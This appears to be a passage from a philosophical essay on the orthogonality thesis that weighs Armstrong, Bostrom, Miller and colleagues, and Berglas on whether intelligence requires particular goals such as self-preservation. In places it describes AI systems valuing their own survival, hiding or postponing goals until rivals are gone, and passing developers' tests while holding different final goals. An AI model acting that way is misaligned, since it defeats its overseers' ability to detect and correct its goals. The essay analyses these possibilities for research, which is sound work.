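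The steps that belong in a plan depend on somebody's end. A language model can write a good plan for a robbery if the text is about someone who wants to rob a bank, and an equally good plan for preventing one if the text is about the bank's head of security. This agrees with Ma and Narayanan's argument that goal-directed action needs a ranking of outcomes, but the ranking can come from a character in the text and last for a single page. If so, the some-ends claim holds for planning but perhaps not for prediction, and the planner's end doesn't have to be lasting or its own.

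The particular-ends claim is also harder to defend because the same model can plan for both the robber and the bank within a minute. Jaeger would reply that the model only imitates the plans of living people, who did have the necessary ends. That is hard to refute with any system that learned from human text.

### A cleaner test

A better experiment would use agents that have learned from no human text. Dreamer is a reasonable starting point because it learned Minecraft by its own trial and error. But Hafner and colleagues also gave it a small reward for regaining health and a small penalty for losing it, and did not investigate whether this helped. An experimenter would have to remove those rewards, because they give the agent the goal in question.

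An experiment could give two groups of agents the same network and the same amount of training, but different rewards. One group would earn rewards only for staying in operation, and the other only for the number of blue blocks in a certain valley, whether or not the agent was still operating. To deal with Taylor's point, the experimenter could give both groups the kind of extra reward that Ng and colleagues described, which would help them learn without changing which behaviour was best. The experimenter would also have to report every failed run, for the same reason that Alberch wanted records of dead embryos. Discarding the failures would be a form of selection, and nobody could then tell whether a missing type of agent was impossible or had been discarded.

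After training, both groups would get new goals in the same world, such as reaching a mountain or trapping an animal. This would show how much of what each group had learned could be used for other purposes, as the salt experiment did with rats. If cognition requires an interest in self-maintenance, the block agents should either do much worse than the others or have developed that interest anyway. Otherwise, the two groups should do about equally well. Poor results from the block agents would be ambiguous, because blue blocks might just be hard to learn from. Good results would be stronger evidence that cognition doesn't require this interest, though Jaeger and colleagues could still object that Minecraft is a small world, with a fixed list of materials and rules.

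The most important trials would be those in which an agent could add blocks to the valley only by destroying itself. An agent that valued survival for its own sake should hesitate to die for a few more blocks, whereas one that valued survival only as a means of adding blocks should work out that dying was worth it and destroy itself.

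## What each explanation implies for the orthogonality thesis

A single intelligent agent that cared only about blue blocks would support the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis, because it would show that intelligence can exist with such a goal. It would be weak evidence about the likelihood version, which is about the minds that actually get made. The explanations of the coupling also affect the two versions differently.

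### Which minds are possible

The claim that every mind must want something is compatible with the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis. It rules out minds without goals, but Bostrom's thesis requires only that a mind's goal could be almost anything.

The particular-ends claim is a greater threat to the orthogonality thesis, but only if it applies to every mind. Suppose it is true of living things because they have to keep producing themselves. An organism whose final goal was counting sand would then be impossible, but an intelligent machine could still have that goal, and one such machine would be enough to show that intelligence and that goal can be combined. Jaeger rules out this machine by denying that anything that isn't alive could really think. The refutation of the thesis depends entirely on that claim, and the arguments for it are weak.

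Even an end that every mind had to have might not restrict minds very much. If every thinker must value its own existence but nothing fixes how much, an agent might value each counted grain of sand at 1 and each further year of its own operation at 0.001. It would give up 999 years of operation for one more grain. The thesis would strictly be false, because no agent could care about sand alone, but in practice this agent would be very hard to tell apart from Bostrom's. To rule it out, a defender of the particular-ends claim would have to show that self-maintenance must outweigh other ends, and people on hunger strike suggest that it needn't.

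In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong describes how a system could be made to pursue another goal even if its overriding wish were to survive. Some people will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and the victim in one system. A capable part wants above all to survive. A much simpler part measures progress on another goal, such as counting grains of sand, and erases the capable part if progress is too slow. The system as a whole then works hard at counting sand.

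Whether sand is its final goal depends on how we define a final goal. Armstrong's test is whether an agent achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and the whole system passes. But the capable part counts sand only to stay alive, and it would stop if it found a way to disable the threat. The example therefore doesn't produce a mind that wants sand for its own sake, but it does suggest that even if thinking required a wish to survive, we could learn very little from that wish about how an intelligent system would spend its time.

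The contingency reading removes an objection to the possibility version of the thesis, since it explains why animals all pursue the same family of ends without assuming that other combinations of intelligence and ends are impossible. But it doesn't show that those combinations are possible, so it doesn't prove the thesis.

### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong argues for the orthogonality thesis, but first admits that it is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a true statement it can't prove. Each gain in intelligence changes the statement this agent has to prove.

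Bostrom had already made an exception for a mind that urgently wants to be stupid. Armstrong excludes every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals that are too complicated for an agent to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or twenty years to check each time. His restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

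*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) objects that such exceptions defeat the thesis. Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in 2012 but dropped the word from his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. The essay argues that vast numbers of goals are too complex for a given mind or would undermine themselves. That is probably true, but excluding them can still leave infinitely many others. The exceptions matter for the coupling of intelligence and motive only if they cover the goals that animals lack. One such goal, counting the sand on Boracay, is easy to describe and has nothing to do with the counter's intelligence, so neither of Armstrong's exclusions applies. The essay also accepts that final goals could vary much more than our experience of people and animals suggests.

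Armstrong's direct argument starts with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. The definition works equally well with any signal, so in theory the highest intelligence can go with any goal that a reward can measure. Because no computer could run AIXI, Armstrong imagines asking a similar agent to design an intelligent agent that could exist in the real world and whose goal is to count sand. A successful design would show that such an agent is possible. But if any physical thinker must care about maintaining itself, even a designer with unlimited resources would fail, so the thought experiment can't settle whether intelligence and motive can be separated in this way.

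Armstrong then spells out what denying the thesis involves. Anyone who denies it must believe that, for some goal *G*:

1. No efficient agent with goal *G* can exist in the real world.
2. A being with unlimited intelligence, time and resources that wanted *G* would fail to design such an agent.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
4. A rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve *G* itself.
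5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could produce an efficient agent with goal *G*.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressures could produce one.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but he also says that the later ones all follow from the first, which limits how much the list can prove. A physicist who denies that perpetual motion machines are possible must also believe that no society could build one in a million years and that none could evolve. The physicist can accept these consequences because there are very good reasons for the original denial. Armstrong's list shows how good the reasons for denying the orthogonality thesis would have to be.

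The fourth claim seems particularly hard to believe, since a rich country that badly wanted to count the sand on Boracay could surely do so. A defender of the particular-ends claim can reply that the counters would still be people who ate, slept and went home to their families. Their success would show that people can use their intelligence for someone else's goal, as a hired surveyor does, but not that intelligence can exist without the usual human goals.

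Armstrong's argument about "oracles", systems that accurately answer questions about the world, has a similar limitation. If we could build a superintelligent oracle, we could connect it to a simpler agent that wanted *G*. The agent would ask what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that best served *G*. Anyone who denies that this could work, he argues, must believe that only systems with certain goals can have a general skill at prediction. That is difficult to believe when language models can plan both for a robber and for the bank. Jaeger could still insist that a true oracle would have to be alive, with ends of its own.

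The seventh claim bears most directly on the coupling. Ruling out sand-counters requires that no kind of selection could produce one, not just that natural selection on Earth never has. It would be difficult for ordinary natural selection to do so. Even if female birds mated only with males that counted sand well, the males would still have to eat and escape from hawks long enough to mate, so they would need other ends as well.

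But a programmer could arrange selection differently. Suppose each program runs for exactly ten minutes, whatever it does, and the programmer copies the programs that counted sand most accurately. A program that spent time protecting itself would count less and leave fewer copies, so selection would remove the goal of self-preservation. This arrangement might only ever produce simple counting programs, but someone who denies Armstrong's thesis for sand-counting has to believe that no such arrangement could produce an intelligent one.

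### The strong and weak forms

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The strong form is that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak form is that for more or less any pair of intelligence level and final goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible.

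The weak form, which is close to the possibility version, is true if a sand-counter could exist on a quiet island with reliable power and no rivals. The strong form requires that one could also exist in a crowded jungle. If "compatible" means that an agent can keep both its intelligence and its goal for long, natural selection provides counterexamples. In the model with four types of animal, intelligent animals with idle ends almost disappeared within 20 generations. Anyone who explains the coupling by this kind of selection must therefore reject the strong form, but can still accept the weak one.

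Miller and colleagues reject the strong form for another reason. An agent may change its own goals because others can see them. In one example, an artificial agent promises to reward a woman called Alice if she plays nicely in a game. Once she has done so, the agent gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice can foresee this, so she plays meanly and the agent is worse off. Suppose the agent could visibly change its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, so that breaking a promise counted as a heavy loss. Alice could then trust it, and the change would be worthwhile even by the agent's original goals. A more intelligent agent would find more opportunities like this, so its final goals would depend partly on its intelligence.

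Bostrom accepts exceptions of this kind. An agent might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others check that it had adopted this goal. It might also delete part of its goals if that part took a lot of resources to store and was unlikely ever to affect a decision.

How much an agent's goals change should depend on the other agents around it. According to Miller and colleagues, the full thesis applies to an agent far more powerful than anything around it, because such an agent doesn't need anyone's trust. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably change its goals to some extent. In extremely competitive surroundings, they think, an agent would abandon almost all of its original goals.

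### What the animal record predicts about other minds

A century ago, only animals could plan routes, so anything that could plan a route almost certainly got hungry. Software can now plan routes without getting hungry. Intelligence wasn't what made the animals hungry, and a better clue to hunger was that they had evolved, since even bacteria respond when food runs short.

On the contingency reading, animals are a good guide to other evolved minds but a poor one to minds made in other ways. Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what an intelligent machine will pursue. If its designers were able to give it a stable goal, we can ask what they wanted. If it is a detailed copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. And whatever its final goal is, we can work out what would help it reach that goal. The first two methods rely on knowing the machine's origin, and the third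 doesn't tell us its final goal.

The likelihood version could be false even if the contingency reading is right. If most builders of intelligent machines copied human brains, most of those machines would have human goals. Armstrong also expects the first AIs to come from teams with particular aims and methods, so the AIs' goals would cover only a small part of the possible range. In both cases, we would be predicting the machines' goals from their makers' choices rather than from the machines' intelligence.

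Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail for the superintelligent machines that people build. "Incompleteness" means that none of these machines could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence" means that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds convergence much less plausible, because designers would resist it. People who wanted *G* would try to stop their machine from drifting towards another goal, and a machine that wanted *G* would do the same when designing its successor. He adds that failing to produce the intended goal is no reason to expect convergence, since archers who miss a target usually scatter their arrows.

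Several people think, however, that competition would push the goals of intelligent machines in one direction.

### The argument from competition

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis accept that natural selection gave animals their ends, and expect it to act on machines too. Berglas (2014), in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, imagines several superintelligent machines that make paperclips. An error removes that goal from one of them. Because this machine no longer uses resources to make paperclips, it gradually becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. Berglas compares giving a machine an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. With skill, the pencil may stay up for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind will knock it over, and it won't stand up again by itself.

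Berglas concludes that every agent's only ultimate goal is to exist. This confuses what selection favours with what the survivors want. Selection favoured jays that left descendants, but it did so by making them want to hide food. Commenters on the post also pointed out that people sometimes choose celibacy or die for strangers. A more defensible conclusion is that competition would leave machines with ends that usually help them persist, as it left animals with hunger and fear.

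The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed "basic AI drives", such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, that would be useful to machines with almost any goal. Bostrom treats these drives as means to other ends, but the philosopher Nick Land thinks they are the ends that intelligence really has. In a passage quoted in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land rejects the idea that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. He thinks intelligence tends above all to increase itself, and that a system held back by some other goal would lose to one that wasn't.

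*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, draws on Land but is more careful about what it denies. It accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip-maker exists among all possible minds, but rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that such goals are likely to last through realistic training, self-modification and competition. A machine devoted to paperclips would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changed, resist changes that made its motives more adaptable, and compete with rivals that had no such commitment. The essay argues that all this uses resources, which could make the machine lose a close competition.

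There is little support among animals for the idea that competition leads to ever more intelligence. One reader of the essay pointed out that ants are enormously successful because they are well suited to their particular surroundings. Many small programs that copied themselves quickly might similarly defeat a few brilliant ones. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, for which it now has less use.

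Another version of the argument holds that selection shapes intelligence and goals together, so that an animal's picture of the world fits its ends, as Tooby and colleagues argue about snakes. An agent can pursue only goals it can represent, so a roundworm with 302 neurons can avoid heat but can't want to win at chess. This limit mostly affects simple minds, as Bostrom had already allowed. Some goals will be too complicated even for a very intelligent agent, because it is still smaller than the world, but Armstrong excluded those from the thesis as well. If selection does shape intelligence and goals together, selection for something else should produce a different pair that also fit each other. We would then need to know what was doing the selecting before we could predict a machine's goals.

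### Four premises

Competition would give machines the kinds of goals it gave animals only if machines varied in their goals and new machines inherited goals from old ones. Machines would also have to compete, so that some types spread at the expense of others, and goals that didn't help a machine compete would have to put it at a disadvantage.

If all four are true, even a small disadvantage will eventually leave a type of machine with almost none of the resources. Suppose one type spends 1 per cent of its resources on paperclips and so falls behind its rival by 1 per cent in each round of competition. If the two types start with equal resources, the paperclip-makers will have 27 per cent of the total after 100 rounds and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. But in Berglas's story the rival starts as a single error. If it began with a millionth of the paperclip-makers' resources, it would need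 about 1,375 rounds to catch up. One reader of Berglas's post argued that the original machine would destroy such rivals early, because doing so would produce more paperclips in the long run.

The competition premise fails if one system has no serious rivals, a situation Bostrom calls a "singleton". Berglas accepts that natural selection would not apply to such a system, but he doubts it would be stable, because its parts would compete with one another. If one part developed a better program for proving theorems, for example, the rest would adopt it and the old program would disappear. But the new program would spread because it was better at proving theorems, which would help the machine with whatever goal it had, and the program wouldn't need any wish to exist. A part that multiplied at the expense of the whole would be more like a cancer, and human bodies usually suppress cancers for decades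 despite having trillions of cells.

The April essay adds that a singleton would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. These tasks would give it good reasons to stay intelligent, but not to stop wanting paperclips. The essay doesn't claim this kind of lock-in is impossible, and calls the possibility "the real crux".

Deliberate copying affects the premises about variation and inheritance. An animal can't choose which mutations its young will have, but a machine that made its own successors could check whether their goals matched its own. Suppose it kept three copies of its goal and corrected any copy that differed from the other two. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, the chance that at least two would be corrupted in the same interval would be about three in a trillion. Today's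 neural networks don't keep their goals in a separate file, so checking those goals would be much harder. As another of Berglas's readers pointed out, a machine could want to preserve its goals without being able to.

There is good reason to think that a machine able to change its goal would usually want to keep it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip-maker considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It still has its old goal when it decides, so it picks whichever option would lead to more paperclips, which is usually to keep that goal. In one of Häggström's exceptions, a more powerful machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems orders the paperclip-maker to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the powerful machine will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the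 powerful machine will maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip-maker agrees, because that leads to more paperclips.

Copying would also change which ends were useful. Bostrom points out that software that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to protect any one copy. A group of identical machines might do best if each shut itself down whenever another could make better use of the hardware, much as a worker bee dies defending the hive. Berglas expects that machines would not need parental love, because they would have no children to raise. Even if competition restored a link between intelligence and ends that promote survival, those ends might not closely resemble animal drives.

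For now, people do much of the selecting among AI systems, funding and copying those they find useful and abandoning the rest. Berglas compares this with farming, where people breed horses to be fast and pigs to be fat. Goals can vary, pass from one version to the next, and help or harm a system's chances of being kept, but which goals make no difference depends on what people want. If developers discard models that resist shutdown, a strong drive to survive becomes a disadvantage, as fear of people was for Belyaev's foxes. But developers can select only for what they can detect. A model with other goals would pass if it behaved well in every test, and so would its copies. Human selection is therefore likely to make models behave similarly in tests, but their final goals could still differ. Language models may also learn several sets of values from human writing before this selection begins.

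### Wanting to survive as a means

The premise that idle goals put a machine at a disadvantage is the hardest to defend, because an intelligent agent can postpone its goal. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible could wait until it had no rivals before making any, and until then compete for energy and hardware just as hard as a machine that wanted only to survive. The 1 per cent disadvantage would shrink to the resources needed to store the goal and occasionally consult it. If that took a millionth of the machine's resources in each round, it would take about 690,000 rounds to fall to half the size of its rival.

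Selection can't favor either of two agents that always act alike, even if they want different things. A newborn mammal has to want milk before it can reason, but a machine that could reason well from the start might need no such drive. It could look after itself in order to make paperclips, and competition would give it no reason to change that goal.

Competition would remove impatient machines. As Berglas's readers noted in a discussion, a machine that valued a paperclip today much more than one tomorrow would spend its resources too early and lose. But a machine can be patient about almost any goal, so removing the impatient ones wouldn't give the rest the same goals.

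In another reply, the April essay argues that a machine's motives must also hold up under reflection, and that a reflective machine would notice that its goal was an accident of training. But many people know that natural selection gave them their love for their children, and they don't love them any less. The essay also points out that human motives tend to broaden, as when an urge to explore the next valley eventually led people to map the radiation left over from the early universe. This may well be a general tendency, but it doesn't show that everyone's goals broaden in the same direction, since some people study the universe while others, in another of the essay's examples, ruin their lives over chess.

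A postponed goal might be lost by accident. Some cave fish have lost their sight, partly because mutations that damaged their eyes did them no harm in the dark. If competition never ended, a goal of making paperclips that never affected what a machine did could decay in a similar way, unless the machine kept checking it. If competition ended, a machine that still had the goal would start making paperclips, and its behaviour would differ from its rival's for the first time.

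Miller and colleagues describe conditions in which postponing a goal wouldn't help. Many machines compete for the resources they need to survive, and any machine slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. They all have the same technology and don't coordinate to limit the competition. They can also partly see one another's goals, and they prefer allies that care more about treating allies well. Let *p* be the share of a machine's values that it devotes to influencing others in this way, leaving 1 − *p* for its original goal. If a higher *p* always brings more resources, a machine at 0.50 will lose to one at 0.51, which will lose to one at 0.52, and so on until *p* is close to 1. A patient paperclip-maker would lose too, because its neighbours would object to its goal even while it wasn't acting on it.

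This gives idle goals a disadvantage that patience can't remove, but only if the machines can read one another's goals and all the other conditions hold. The machines could stop the process by agreeing on a maximum value of *p*, though each would have an incentive to cheat. Competition might also preserve more than one set of values. Miller and colleagues give the example of a population of aggressive and passive machines. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aggressive machine gains 4 when it meets a passive one, which gains 1. Two passive machines gain 2 each, and two aggressive machines fight and gain nothing. The population will settle at two-thirds aggressive and one-third passive, where both types gain 4/3 on average and neither can replace the other.

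Miller and colleagues also think that a machine would probably never give up its original goal completely. A paperclip-maker could refuse any change to its values that it expected to result in fewer paperclips in the long run. The machines would then end up with very similar goals, but each might keep a trace of its original goal.

The argument from competition is therefore most convincing for machines that have competed closely for a long time, copied themselves imperfectly, and been unable to hide or postpone their idle goals. The likelihood version of the orthogonality thesis could well be false for those machines. But the first very intelligent machines would not have gone through this process. As one of Berglas's readers pointed out, natural selection needs time, and until it has had enough, a machine's goals would depend mainly on how people made it.

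The April essay names some observations that would count against its view, such as agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beating, in complex environments, agents that pursued intelligence for its own sake. Researchers could test this in a more demanding version of Ackley and Littman's simulated world, where agents inherit their goals. They would need to include patient agents with idle goals, because the argument from competition has the most trouble ruling those out.

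The table shows what each position would mean for the thesis. The strong form here is the claim that intelligent agents could keep almost any final goal in any environment.

| If this is true | Possibility version | Strong form | Likelihood version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some-ends claim | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Particular-ends claim, for living minds only | True if machines that aren't alive can think and have other goals | Unaffected for machines that aren't alive | Intelligence tells us little about the goals of machines |
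| Particular-ends claim, for all minds | False as stated, though minds might combine the required ends with almost any others | False | Intelligence reveals the required ends, but perhaps little about the rest |
| Contingency reading | Loses an objection but still needs separate support | False where selection removes minds with idle ends | Depends on how people or other processes make minds |
| Contingency reading, with long competition that penalises idle goals | Unaffected | False in those surroundings | Probably false for the survivors, unless they can pursue survival as a means to other goals |
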